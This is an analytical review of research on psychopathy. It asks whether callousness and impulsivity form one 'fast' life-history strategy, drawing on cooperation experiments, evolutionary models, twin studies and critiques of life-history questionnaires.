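Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, recruited 60 male students from 448 men who had completed a psychopathy questionnaire, 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each student played 40 rounds with the same partner, who could be a high or low scorer, and received 1 cent a point on top of a fixed payment. T was 5, R was 2.5, P was 1 and S was 0, which puts the threshold against an unforgiving partner at 0.625. Because R was the average of T and S, players could earn as much by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round, so some of the defections may have been a form of cooperation.

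High scorers were not reliably more likely to defect. Their odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 2.47, so a substantial difference remains possible. The two groups differed more in how they responded to a partner's defection. High scorers defected in the next round 78 per cent of the time and low scorers 68 per cent. Without provocation, the rates were 42 and 45 per cent. The test for retaliation treated every choice as independent, although the same 60 students made all of them, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

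High and low scorers won almost the same total, at 73.48 and 74.00 points respectively. High scorers had an advantage only in a regression that adjusted for the player's own choice, the partner's type and previous choice, and the round. In that analysis they earned 0.54 points more per round, but lost 1.04 points if their partner was also a high scorer.

The 0.54 points must come from partners who cooperated more, not from cheating, because a player's payoff depends only on the two choices in that round and the regression holds his own choice constant. Mixed pairs defected less than pairs of the same type. The low scorers in mixed pairs also seemed to benefit, by an estimated 0.33 points a round, although that figure was not statistically reliable.

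Balbuena and colleagues suggest that the threat of harsh retaliation discouraged partners from defecting, and that psychopathic traits may therefore even promote cooperation. A player who retaliates to protect his later earnings is thinking ahead, but one who wants revenge may not be. The experimenters did not ask the students about their motives.

Harsh partners may also be a problem for people with psychopathic traits. In *The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains*, 177 undergraduates played against computer opponents that ranged from very lenient to very harsh. According to Balbuena and colleagues' summary of the published results, fearless dominance, a bold and socially confident side of psychopathy, was an advantage against forgiving opponents and a disadvantage against harsh ones.

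### Measuring patience in minutes

Students in these experiments typically received all their winnings after the session, so a point from the first round arrived no sooner than a point from the last. If the experimenters had paid after every round, the wait for the next payment would have been about a minute. Even the steep discounter with a k of 0.07 per day discounts a payment one minute away by less than one part in ten thousand. His δ from one round to the next is close to 1, far above any of the thresholds. Someone who discounts money steeply therefore has almost as much reason to cooperate in these games as anyone else.

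People may defect in repeated games because they distrust the partner, want to beat him, expect him to forgive them, or are not thinking about the next round at all. Only the last reason is a kind of short-termism. The evidence that impulsive people defect more is weak. Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies*, had 192 people play 30 rounds online against a tit-for-two-tats program. Cooperation correlated at −0.02 with self-centred impulsivity and at −0.17 with fearless dominance. In another online experiment, with 314 players, *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* found that disinhibited people had shorter runs of cooperation but cooperated as often overall.

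The stakes were also tiny. The students in Balbuena and colleagues' experiment won about 74 cents each from the game, and the offenders in Scheeff and colleagues' study won about two euros. A person might retaliate on a whim for a few cents but think carefully before risking his job. Students are seldom very psychopathic, so the high scorers among them may not be unusually psychopathic. An experiment that could detect steep discounting would pay people at each round, leave days or weeks between rounds, and measure callousness and discounting separately.

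The threshold strictly applies only when the partnership has no known end. If a player knows which round is the last, he has nothing to lose by defecting in it. His partner expects this and so has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players who both reason this way will defect from the beginning, however patient they are.

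### Exploiters in groups

Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth studied how high scorers affect the people around them in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* (2019). They put 190 students in small groups and linked each group in a ring, so that every student had two neighbours. In each of 50 rounds, a student could pay 10 points per neighbour to give each of them 60. A selfish student with two unforgiving neighbours would need little patience to cooperate, because cooperating would earn more at any δ above about 0.17.

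The odds of cooperating were roughly 60 per cent lower in groups where about half the members were high scorers than in groups with none. Groups with about 20 per cent high scorers did not differ reliably from groups with none. Once the analysis accounted for group composition, a student's own score made no reliable difference. Testori and colleagues conclude that high scorers made the whole group less cooperative. But there were only 23 groups, and the analysis did not account for group members' influence on one another, so the effect is less certain than it appears. The "high scorers" were also the top quarter of a sample whose average score was about two standard deviations below the averages of two earlier samples.

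If a few exploiters leave cooperation largely intact, they should have plenty of victims, as the theory of rare cheaters requires. Experiments with students can't show whether exploiters would then become more common, so Balbuena and colleagues simulated a population in which 90 per cent of the players behaved like their low scorers, 5 per cent like their high scorers, and 5 per cent followed tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Types that earned more than average became more common. Tit-for-tat drove out both other types in all 50 runs.

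The researchers then replaced tit-for-tat with a less strict variant, which defected without provocation 15 per cent of the time and let 15 per cent of defections go unpunished. The high scorers' way of playing then took over in all 50 runs. Tit-for-tat had done well because two players using it earned 100 points each from 40 rounds together, but two players using the variant earned only 86 each.

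The high scorers beat the low scorers by about one point in 40 rounds. That margin came partly from the difference between 42 and 45 per cent in unprovoked defection, which could easily have arisen by chance among 60 students. The simulation also ended with a single type each time, so it doesn't explain why psychopathic people would remain a minority. But the high scorers won without being impatient, since a point counted the same in every round and none of the strategies discounted the future.

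Another simulation did combine selfishness with risk-taking, a kind of short-termism. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* (Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle, 2022) used a public-goods game, in which members of a community contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Selfish agents gathered 80 per cent of the resources available to them, at the risk of dying, and contributed a fifth of what they gathered. Generous agents gathered 50 per cent without that risk and contributed everything.

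The selfish agents started as a tenth of the population and grew to about 85 per cent of it when their risk of dying was 25 per cent. With no such risk, the population outgrew its resources and died out. But every selfish agent in the model was also a risk-taker, and every generous one avoided risk. Testing whether selfishness succeeds better with risk-taking than without it would have required adding cautious selfish agents and generous agents who took risks.

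## How a dangerous environment could favour haste

Exploiting people does not require impatience, so an evolutionary account of psychopathy must explain the impatience separately. One explanation comes from life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy among growth, survival, mating and parenting. Where many people die young, someone who waits for a larger gain may not live to collect it, so selection could favour people who take what they can early. Some researchers add that callousness helps such people succeed, and regard psychopathy as an extreme version of this strategy.

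### Three trade-offs

An animal that breeds now uses energy it could have spent on growing, fighting infection or repairing its body, all of which would improve its chances of breeding later. *Life history theory and evolutionary psychology* (Del Giudice, Gangestad and Kaplan, 2015) treats this choice between current and later reproduction as one of three basic trade-offs.

Parents also have to choose between the number and the quality of their offspring. They do best to invest in a child until the same food or time would add more to their reproductive success if spent on having another. This point usually comes before the first child has had everything that could help it. A parent with 100 units to invest who does best by giving each child 20 should have five children. If disease kills so many children that anything above 10 units per child brings no benefit, the parent should have ten.

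The remaining trade-off is between mating and parenting. A father who spends time looking for new partners has less time for the children he already has. This trade-off matters more for men, who can father many children in a short time, than for women, who can usually have only one child at a time. But where women prefer men who look after children, good parenting also attracts partners.

A life-history strategy is the combination of choices an organism makes about reproduction, mating, survival and parenting. Fast strategies favour early reproduction and mating, while slow ones favour later reproduction, survival and parenting. These choices need not be conscious. Del Giudice (2014) points out in *An Evolutionary Life History Framework for Psychopathology* that a hormonal switch can be enough to make them.

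Trade-offs are hard to see when researchers compare different people. Someone who spends more on a car has less left for a house, yet rich people tend to have both big cars and big houses. Similarly, a healthy woman with plenty of food may have many children and also live long. Among the Ache, South American hunter-gatherers, women who started having children early went on to have them at a faster rate, with no apparent reduction in their survival.

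### From species to individual people

Biologists first used the contrast between fast and slow to compare species. Sear (2020), in *Do human ‘life history strategies’ exist?*, recounts that early work emphasised crowding. Biologists thought selection favoured early and frequent breeding where unpredictable events killed animals regardless of crowding, and later, less frequent breeding where the environment was already full. By 1990 researchers saw the death rate as the main explanation, and they placed species on a continuum from fast ones such as the mouse, which breeds early and soon dies, to slow ones such as the elephant.

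Psychologists then applied the continuum to humans, beginning with J. Philippe Rushton in 1985, according to *Life History and Child Development* (Chang and Lu, 2025). Rushton also ranked racial groups from fast to slow, which drew criticism. Later researchers did not pursue that ranking, but they did adopt his idea of comparing individuals. In 1991 Jay Belsky, Laurence Steinberg and Patricia Draper argued that childhood conditions push people towards one end or the other. From 2004 Figueredo and colleagues treated the continuum as a heritable dimension of personality.

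Extending the argument from species to individuals requires a further assumption. Mice and elephants differ because selection acted on their ancestors for millions of years, but two neighbours can differ in this way only if they inherited different genes or if human development responds to local conditions. Some animals do respond to local conditions. *Using sequence analysis to test if human life histories are coherent strategies* (2020) describes field experiments on wild cichlid fish in which harsh conditions early and late in life changed how the fish divided resources between growth and reproduction.

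The range of traits also grew. The original continuum covered body size, age at first birth, number of offspring and lifespan. At the fast end, Chang and Lu add impulsivity, risk-taking, discounting of the future and an antagonistic, self-centred way of dealing with others. Psychologists therefore added callousness when they extended the theory to human behaviour, and it is not part of the comparison of species.

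### How danger reduces the value of waiting

The hazard rate, written μ, is the chance per unit of time that someone dies or otherwise drops out before collecting a later payoff. If it stays constant, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), so a benefit B that arrives after t years is worth

B·e^(−μt)

Suppose a person can take a benefit of 1 now or a benefit of 2 in ten years. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, the later benefit is worth 1.81, so he should wait. At 0.1 a year it is worth 0.74, so he should take the 1. The two options are equally good at a hazard rate of about 0.07.

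The hazard rate μ acts like a fixed yearly discount factor of e^(−μ), which is 0.99 in the safer place and 0.90 in the more dangerous one. The argument therefore gives a reason to discount the future steeply, but not to act without thinking.

The risk of death also cannot explain discounting as steep as psychologists find in some people. A person with a k of 0.07 per day values 100 due in 30 days at about 32. A hazard rate of 0.1 a year would justify valuing it at about 99. To justify 32, the hazard rate would have to be so high that he had only about a one in a million chance of surviving the year.

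Defenders of the theory can reply that selection may have given people a general tendency to prefer early rewards when life seems dangerous, rather than an ability to calculate the risk accurately. That tendency could affect choices over a few weeks as well as over decades. Defenders can also point to hazards other than death, such as thieves taking a stored harvest or partners breaking promises. But the hazard calculation then no longer predicts how impatient a person should be, only that people in dangerous places should be more impatient than people in safe ones.

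Danger also gives only a weak reason to cheat regular partners. In the earlier example of a repeated dilemma, a selfish player needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 per round to cooperate. If two players meet once a year and each faces a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the chance that both survive to the next meeting is about 0.82, which is well above 0.5. A selfish man in a very dangerous place should therefore still cooperate with his neighbours, unless the relationship is likely to end for some other reason.

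### From a harsh childhood to psychopathic traits

Children can't know the local death rate, so the theory needs cues to it that could shape their development. Belsky, Steinberg and Draper proposed that family life provides these cues. As Del Giudice summarises their hypothesis, harsh parenting, family conflict and insecure attachment should lead to early puberty, impulsivity, less cooperation and exploitative treatment of other people. The hypothesis resembles Mealey's account of secondary sociopathy in that hardship produces antisocial behaviour, but it adds that hardship also makes puberty earlier.

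Later studies found many of the expected associations. Del Giudice reports that harsh parenting and insecure attachment predict early puberty in girls, early sexual activity, unstable relationships and many partners. James Chisholm found that women with insecure attachments expected shorter lives and were less willing to wait for larger rewards. Women who expected shorter lives and were less willing to wait also tended to have had sex earlier, had more partners and become mothers younger.

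These associations don't show that a harsh childhood caused the rest. Impulsive parents may treat their children harshly and also pass on genes for impulsivity. The findings on puberty fit psychopathy poorly, because early stress seems to bring puberty forward in girls but not in boys, while psychopathy is more common in men.

The Adaptive Calibration Model, proposed by Del Giudice, Ellis and Shirtcliff in 2011, adds a mechanism involving the stress-response system, which consists of the autonomic nervous system and the hormonal pathway from the brain to the adrenal glands. As Ene and colleagues describe the model, a threatening environment activates this system repeatedly, which alters gene expression and hormone levels. In some children, the system eventually settles at a low level of responsiveness, which is the model's "unemotional" pattern.

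People with the unemotional pattern react little to danger or to other people's disapproval. Under the model, this is useful in a harsh environment because it protects them from constant stress and makes it easier to take risks, compete and break rules. The model predicts that the pattern will be more common in males, who have more to gain from risky competition for mates.

Some evidence fits parts of this route. In a study of 561 adoptive families, biological mothers' antisocial behaviour predicted callous-unemotional traits at 27 months in children they had not raised. Positive reinforcement by the adoptive mothers reduced this effect, so both inheritance and upbringing seem to matter for callousness. Male prisoners with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy also had lower rates of anxiety. This is consistent with protection from stress, but people who feel little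 emotion would report less anxiety whatever the origin of the trait.

Neither finding shows that evolution prepared children to become callous in harsh homes. Neglect might instead damage the capacity for concern, as poor food stunts growth. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that, among people raised in harsh conditions, callous people have more surviving children than caring people.

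Del Giudice extended the reasoning to mental disorders in general. He distinguishes a fast spectrum, which goes with impulsivity, disinhibition, low agreeableness and early sexual maturation, from a slow spectrum. On this view, a fast strategy can lead to a diagnosis when a trait is useful but unwelcome to others, or useful in moderation but harmful in excess. A risky strategy may also succeed on average while ruining many of those who follow it. Male elephant seals, for instance, often lose more than they gain by fighting, but those that never fight have no chance to reproduce.

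Del Giudice uses psychopathy to illustrate useful but unwelcome traits. He suggests that reduced empathy, lack of guilt and impulsivity may be "design features of an extreme fast-spectrum strategy" rather than faults. His classification alone can't test this, because he assigns disorders to the fast spectrum partly on the basis of impulsivity and low agreeableness. Psychopathy would meet these criteria even if it were a malfunction.

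### What callousness would add

Callousness could help a fast strategy by making it easier to leave a partner and child. Suppose a child in a safe place has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the father stays and a 50 per cent chance if he leaves. A father who leaves has 0.4 more children on average, and he deserts them too. He then averages 0.8 surviving children if he stays and 0.7 if he leaves. In a dangerous place, where a child's chances are 40 per cent with him and 30 per cent without him, he averages 0.4 if he stays and 0.42 if he leaves.

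Affection and guilt would keep a father at home in both places. Staying helps him to reproduce in the safe place, but slightly reduces his reproductive success in the dangerous one. A callous father has no such feelings to overcome, but the effect of leaving on his reproductive success still depends on how much the child needs him. Leaving is worthwhile in the dangerous place because fathers can do little to reduce the danger to children, not because the father himself is in danger.

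This arithmetic doesn't involve impatience. A father who cared as much about descendants born in twenty years as about those born today would get the same answer. The example links callousness to brief relationships, but not to discounting the future or to impulsivity.

Whether a father gains from risky competition depends on his own risk of death. Suppose a fight gives a man an immediate benefit of 1 but carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and he can otherwise expect a benefit of 0.5 a year while he lives. At a hazard rate of μ, his expected future benefits total 0.5/μ. In a safe place where μ is 0.01, this total is 50, so his average loss from fighting is 5 and he should avoid the fight. Where μ is 0.1, the total is only 5, so his average loss is 0.5 and he should fight.

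A man in this position benefits from being unafraid and from not minding if he hurts his opponent. Del Giudice calls insensitivity to threats an asset for an extreme risk-taker, and he extends the argument to insensitivity to social feedback. But fearlessness and callousness can occur separately, as in a fearless mountain rescuer who is kind or a callous poisoner who is cautious. On this argument, danger favours fearlessness directly, and it favours callousness only where the risky act also harms somebody.

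### Whether a higher death rate favours early reproduction

In the hazard calculation, a benefit is safe once a person has taken it. This is true of a meal, but a child born today faces the same dangers as its parent. Suppose a person can have one child now or two in ten years, and everyone faces a hazard rate of 0.1 at every age. The parent has a 0.37 chance of surviving the ten years, so waiting produces 0.74 children on average. A child born now has the same 0.37 chance of being alive at that point. Waiting therefore leaves twice as many descendants on average, just as it would in a safe place.

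The early child might have children of its own within those ten years, which is an advantage of starting early. But this advantage doesn't grow with the danger. If a family adds members at a rate of 0.05 per person a year, one child born now becomes on average e^(0.5), or 1.65, descendants after ten years, before counting deaths. Deaths then reduce both the 1.65 and the 2 in the same proportion, whatever the hazard rate.

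The general result follows from the equation that biologists use to calculate the growth rate r of a strategy:

Σ e^(−rx)·l(x)·m(x) = 1

The sum runs over all ages x, where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. An extra hazard d at every age multiplies l(x) by e^(−dx), and the equation then holds again if r falls by d. Every strategy's growth rate falls by the same amount, so the strategy that grew fastest before still does. A higher death rate at all ages therefore need not favour earlier reproduction, which is the theoretical objection to the claim that danger favours haste.

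Real populations can't grow without limit, so the result also depends on how crowding holds them back. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017) modelled several ways it could do so in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*. More extrinsic mortality, meaning deaths that an organism can do little to avoid, leaves a population less crowded. In the models, the extra deaths changed the age at maturity if crowding had been reducing births or killing the young. If crowding had been acting on survival instead, the extra deaths had no effect on the age at maturity, because the relief from crowding fully made up for them.

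A similar problem affects a well-known model of human evolution, in which the age at maturity evolves together with investment in survival. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* (2015) reanalysed that model and found that its results do not hold under many forms of population regulation, although it calls the underlying hypothesis promising.

The effect of a high death rate also depends on the age at which people die. Del Giudice and colleagues note that high death rates among adults favour early maturity and reproduction concentrated in a short period. High death rates among the young also favour early maturity, but with reproduction spread over a longer period. Unpredictable changes in the death rate of the young favour later maturity. Growing up in a violent and unstable place may therefore favour haste in some respects and delay in others.

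### Hunger, death and the two-tier model

Food is often scarce in dangerous places, and hunger slows growth. Anthony Volk argues that harsh conditions in the human past therefore led to later puberty, later reproduction and fewer children. *Is the timing of menarche correlated with mortality and fertility rates?* (2019) compared 89 countries and found that girls began to menstruate later where more adult women died. If danger simply favoured a fast strategy, we would expect them to begin earlier.

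*Two tiers, not one* (Ellis, Reid and Kramer, 2024) tries to reconcile the two ideas. The first tier is food, physical exertion and disease, which affect the body directly. Scarcity and illness delay puberty and reduce fertility. The second tier is signs that people nearby are dying, such as funerals or the death of a sibling. These signs lead adults to have more children, and to have them faster, and can also bring puberty forward in children who have enough to eat. Having malaria, for example, tends to lower a woman's fertility, but living where malaria kills many children tends to raise it.

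Across 22 small-scale societies, girls began to menstruate and had their first child about a year earlier for every 10 per cent fall in the proportion of children who survived to age 15. In rich countries, children exposed to violence reached puberty about a quarter of a standard deviation earlier. *Increased Mortality Exposure within the Family Rather than Individual Mortality Experiences Triggers* (2014), a study of three historic populations, found that men and women who had lost siblings in childhood married or had their first child earlier.

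Ellis and colleagues accept that the mathematical objection holds for unpreventable deaths that are equally likely at every age. They define extrinsic mortality differently, as danger that people can reduce only a little with each unit of effort. If more effort to stay healthy or protect a child brings little extra safety, that effort is better spent on reproduction. Formal models predict faster strategies under this definition. But Ellis and colleagues also acknowledge that the hypothesis about child development is "inferred" from life-history theory, not mathematically derived from it.

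Their proposal makes psychopathy harder to place on a single fast-slow continuum. They argue that the age at puberty and the pace of later reproduction can vary separately, so a person can mature late and then have children quickly. In the 22 societies, earlier menstruation strongly predicted an earlier first birth but was not significantly related to the total number of children. If even these core traits vary separately, early puberty in a troubled girl is weak evidence that she is following one overall strategy that also includes exploitation.

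The model supports one form of short-termism more directly. Ellis and colleagues cite studies in which exposure to death made people discount the future more steeply, and they suggest that this may lead to earlier reproduction. Their other proposed links between danger and births include wanting more children, using less contraception and giving each child less care. Caring less for one's own children differs from being indifferent to everyone, so these links give little support to the callous traits in the package.

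### Commentaries on the two tiers

The journal published the model with replies by 53 commentators, most of them supportive. *What is essential for life?* (2025) welcomed the model's renewed attention to food and other resources in a field that had focused almost entirely on death rates. *The two-tiered model resolves key questions on extrinsic mortality and fertility* (2025) called the model a clear step forward and discussed how the age of the dead and the timing of the exposure might matter.

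Others attacked particular assumptions, as Ellis and Kramer (2025) recount in *The two-tiered life history model*. Kuzawa, Rosenbaum and Gettler thought a simpler rule, in which energy controls growth and puberty but not adult reproduction, would explain most of the data. They also doubted that ancestral children were often well fed and in great danger at the same time, a condition for selection to favour early puberty in response to danger. Ellis and Kramer replied that the simpler rule can't explain why hunger and signs of death have opposite effects. They also gave examples of hunter-gatherers who mature early despite high child mortality, such as the Savanna Pumé of Venezuela, whose girls first menstruate at 12.9 years on average.

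Volk questioned the direction of the effect, suggesting that people slow down when children survive and become expensive to raise, rather than speeding up when children die. Ellis and Kramer answered that both happen. Figueredo and colleagues suspected that genes produce the associations between death and fertility. Ellis and Kramer accepted that this is often a problem in comparisons between individuals, but pointed to natural disasters and long wars, after which fertility rose in poor countries even though children were growing less. Parents' genes can't explain a rise in fertility after an earthquake, but some parents may have been replacing children who had died.

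Another commentator, Matthias Borgstede, objected on mathematical grounds that extrinsic mortality has no effect on the advantage of early reproduction in an exponentially growing population. Ellis and Kramer accepted the mathematics but called the conclusion misleading, because no population grows exponentially for long. If crowding mainly harms the young, as it seems to in small-scale societies, a higher death rate favours earlier reproduction. This answers the objection only for populations where crowding has that effect.

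Borgstede also saw no reason to expect development within a lifetime to follow the same pattern as evolution across species. Ellis and Kramer replied that organisms often adjust to new conditions during development first and selection then refines those adjustments, so developmental and evolutionary changes tend to go in the same direction. They agreed that researchers should test this in each case rather than assume it.

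### The missing models

Sear objects more generally to the way psychologists use life-history theory. Many of them measure a person's "life history strategy" with questions about relationships, planning and attitudes, none of which concern growth, births or death. She sees some precedent in biology for linking risk-taking to life history, in a model by Wolf and colleagues (2007) in which animals with more to lose in the future should take fewer risks. But the model did not include cooperativeness, and Sear finds little justification for adding a wide range of other behaviours. Reviews of similar ideas about animal personality have also found little support for them.

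Daniel Nettle and Willem Frankenhuis showed that biologists and psychologists who write about "life history theory" rarely cite each other's work. Ene and colleagues summarise their complaint, which is that the biologists derive predictions from mathematical models while the psychologists rely on intuition about which traits suit which strategy. Intuition can be unreliable here, as the example of the two later children who kept their advantage at every hazard rate shows.

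Chang and Lu defend the looser approach because, they say, life-history concepts form "a general framework rather than exact predictions". They argue that concepts drawn from comparisons between species can also explain differences between people, because development responds to the environment. Ellis and Kramer welcome formal models, which could help decide between competing explanations, but warn that a model built on unrealistic assumptions can mislead.

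Both replies are partly persuasive, but a framework that makes no exact predictions can explain almost any result. If callous people turned out to be patient, a psychologist could say that exploitation is a long-term investment that takes planning. Ellis and Kramer's reply also concerns births and puberty, for which models exist. The claim about psychopathy needs a model in which callousness and haste can evolve separately.

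Such a model would compare the reproductive success, W, of four kinds of people. Callousness and haste work together in the sense that matters if

W(callous, hasty) − W(caring, hasty) > W(callous, patient) − W(caring, patient)

For callousness and haste to make each other more useful, callousness must benefit hasty people more than patient ones. This may be true, since someone who grabs early gains probably has more occasions to hurt people. But if callousness and haste were each useful in dangerous places, children who grew up there would develop both, even if neither trait made the other more useful.

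## Whether callousness and impulsivity form one package

An evolutionary explanation of why callousness goes with short-termism is only as good as the evidence that it does. In samples of prisoners, Factor 1 and Factor 2 of Hare's checklist usually correlate at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each factor then accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. If scores on two traits both follow a bell curve, their correlation determines how many people are extreme on both:

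| Correlation between two traits | Share of the top tenth on one trait who are also in the top tenth on the other | Share of the top tenth on one trait who are below average on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.5, someone in the top tenth on Factor 1 is about three times as likely as a randomly chosen person to be in the top tenth on Factor 2. But two thirds of these high scorers are not in the top tenth on Factor 2, and about one in six is below average on it. The separate "callous-conning" group that Lehmann and colleagues found among violent offenders is therefore unsurprising.

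The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.5. The same rater scores both factors from the same interview and file, so a bad impression of the person can raise both scores and inflate the correlation. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation. Prisons also hold a disproportionate number of impulsive people, so the correlation may differ outside them.

Among people who are not in prison, whether callousness and impulsivity appear to form one package depends heavily on the questionnaire. McDonald (2010) gave several questionnaires to 282 American students in *A Life History Approach to the Two Factor Model of Psychopathy*. In the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, which Hare and colleagues modelled on the checklist, correlations between the subscales for manipulation, callousness, an erratic lifestyle and criminal tendencies ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. In the Psychopathic Personality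 Inventory, "coldheartedness" correlated at only 0.25 with "impulsive antisociality", the inventory's broad measure of reckless and exploitative conduct. The traits therefore seem fairly coherent when measured with the first questionnaire, but nearly separate when the same students take the second.

### What twins can show

McDonald cites twin studies in which genes influenced both callousness and impulsivity, the two halves of psychopathy, but different genes could influence each. To test whether some genes influence both, researchers correlate one twin's callousness with the other twin's impulsivity. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation is higher in identical pairs, some genes probably affect both traits.

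Twin studies of adolescents have found that the genetic influences on callousness and impulsivity partly overlap. Suppose the correlation between one twin's callousness and the other's impulsivity is 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.15 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.30, the part of the correlation between the two traits that is due to genes. If the traits correlate at 0.5 within the same person, genes account for 60 per cent of that correlation. If each trait is also 50 per cent heritable, dividing 0.30 by that heritability gives a correlation of 0.6 between the genetic influences on the two traits. Many genetic influences would then affect both traits, but many others would affect only one.

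Shared genes would not show that selection had put callousness and impulsivity together. Zietsch and Sidari (2019) point out in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation* that a genetic correlation also appears when one heritable trait causes another, or when a third trait causes both. For example, an impulsive child might get into so many fights that he stops caring about the people he hurts. Genes for impulsivity would then also be genes for callousness, even though selection had not favored the combination.

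### McDonald's two strategies

McDonald viewed psychopathy as a combination of two strategies. She expected impulsive antisociality to be a fast strategy that develops in harsh families, and fearless dominance, the bold side of psychopathy, to be a slow one that develops in secure families. The two traits were almost unrelated among her students, with a correlation of 0.15 in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and −0.12 in a shorter questionnaire.

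Impulsive antisociality matched the description of a fast strategy in most respects. The standardised coefficient was 0.77 for self-reported impulsivity, 0.46 for interest in uncommitted sex and −0.20 for school grades. But part of this result is circular, because the scale for impulsive antisociality includes questions about failing to plan. McDonald's statistical model fitted badly when impulsivity or uncommitted sex was an outcome. She suspected that the questionnaires overlapped, and dropping one of them improved the fit. Impulsive antisociality did not predict risk-taking in a task where students earned points by inflating a simulated balloon that could burst.

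The case for fearless dominance as a slow strategy is weaker. Bold students were better at adjusting how they came across (coefficient 0.38). But they did not have better grades, and they were slightly more interested in uncommitted sex, the reverse of what a slow strategy implies. McDonald had also expected them to use planned aggression, such as hurting someone to win a game. Planned aggression was instead strongly associated with impulsive antisociality (0.69). She thought this might reflect the large overlap between her measures of planned and angry aggression.

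The predicted link with childhood was weak. Students with more fearless dominance remembered somewhat better family relationships (0.20). Those with more impulsive antisociality remembered somewhat worse ones, but this association was seldom statistically significant in the full sample. Parents' education and income were unrelated to either trait.

*Fast, but not so Furious* (Horsten, Hilbig and colleagues, 2022) reports that McDonald and colleagues (2012) again found that impulsive antisociality went with a fast strategy and fearless dominance with a slow one. This is good evidence that boldness can occur without recklessness, but much weaker evidence about callousness, because a fearless and charming person may be kind. Coldheartedness correlated at only 0.17 with fearless dominance. Impulsive antisociality, meanwhile, includes a scale for readiness to use other people. McDonald's division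 therefore groups exploitation with poor planning, and can't show whether they would separate if researchers measured them individually.

Criminal records suggest that planning and impulsivity can occur in the same person. McDonald describes a study of 315 male prisoners in which psychopaths had more often harmed their victims for material gain, while other prisoners had more often acted out of jealousy or rage, or during a heated argument. In a later study of 106 prisoners, the psychopaths had committed both planned and reactive violence, while the others had committed only reactive violence.

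### Questionnaires about a fast strategy

The Mini-K is the questionnaire that psychologists most often use to place people between fast and slow strategies. It has 20 statements, such as "I avoid taking risks", and a low score indicates a fast strategy. According to Horsten and colleagues, the statements cover six areas:

- insight, planning and control
- the quality of relationships with one's mother and father
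- contact with friends and their support
- contact with family and their support
- avoidance of harm
- involvement in the community

In *The Dark Triad Traits from a Life History Perspective in Six Countries* (2017), Jonason, Foster and colleagues gave the Mini-K and a short Dark Triad questionnaire to students in Hungary, Brazil and the United States. They expected psychopathy to be the fastest of the three traits, as in Jonason's earlier work. Students in Australia, Japan and Russia instead completed a scale of how much they consider the future consequences of their actions. Horsten and colleagues later gave the Mini-K to German adults from an online panel, whose average age was 44.

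| Sample | Measure | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 937 students in three countries | Mini-K | −0.37 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1,032 students in three countries | Consideration of future consequences | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Up to 869 German adults | Mini-K | −0.27 | −0.26 | 0.06 |

Negative correlations mean that people with more of the trait gave faster or less forward-looking answers. The correlations with psychopathy are consistent in direction but modest, since one of −0.37 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation and one of −0.27 for about 7 per cent.

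The coefficient for future consequences also seems to partly reflect differences between countries. Combining countries makes a negative correlation stronger if, for example, students in one country both score higher on psychopathy and consider the future less. Within countries, the correlation with psychopathy was −0.29 in Australia, −0.18 in Russia and −0.13 in Japan, with an average weighted by sample size of about −0.20. The same calculation gives about −0.05 for Machiavellianism.

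Jonason and Tost's *I just cannot control myself*, an earlier pair of studies with 358 participants, found that people with more psychopathic traits had less self-control and gave less weight to future consequences. These results are partly circular because psychopathy questionnaires normally measure recklessness as well as callousness.

### Why a cold person looks fast

The Mini-K has a further problem, because many of its statements concern warm relationships. People who care little about their family and friends will tend to score low, and so seem to follow a fast strategy, even if they plan their lives carefully.

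A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a questionnaire adds a warmth score to an equally variable planning score, and the two are uncorrelated. If callousness correlates at −0.5 with warmth and at 0 with planning, its correlation with the total is −0.5 divided by the square root of 2, or about −0.35. This is close to the result Jonason and colleagues obtained with the Mini-K, even though callous people in the example plan as well as everyone else.

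Horsten and colleagues' other results are consistent with this explanation. Of the twelve unpleasant traits they measured, the Mini-K correlated most strongly, at −0.46, with a brutal form of amoralism, whose scale includes the statement that it is "all the same to me" how other people feel. Greed, which has little to do with warmth towards family and friends, correlated at only −0.14. The common core of all twelve traits correlated at about −0.3. Horsten and colleagues conclude that a fast strategy does not adequately represent what these traits have in common. They add that impulsiveness need not harm anybody, as with an unplanned purchase, and that sadism does not require short-term thinking.

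Similar overlaps affect the evidence that the Mini-K measures a single strategy. *On the psychometric study of human life history strategies* (2017) criticises an analysis by Figueredo and colleagues in which Mini-K scores predicted the warmth of people's relationships with their parents and partners. The Mini-K includes questions about the warmth of those relationships, so the predictor and the outcome partly measured the same thing. Most earlier studies had also used exploratory methods, which summarise how answers go together without testing whether a single dimension fits them.

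The same paper tested this with nationally representative data on middle-aged adults. It found two dimensions, competition for mates and "Super-K", which is a broad version of what the Mini-K is supposed to measure. If there were a single fast-slow continuum, people who compete hard for mates should be low on Super-K, but the two dimensions were statistically independent. People who grew up in better-off families tended to compete more for mates, and unpredictability in childhood did not predict this competition. So even the preference for brief relationships, which is central to a fast strategy, may be largely separate from the other traits.

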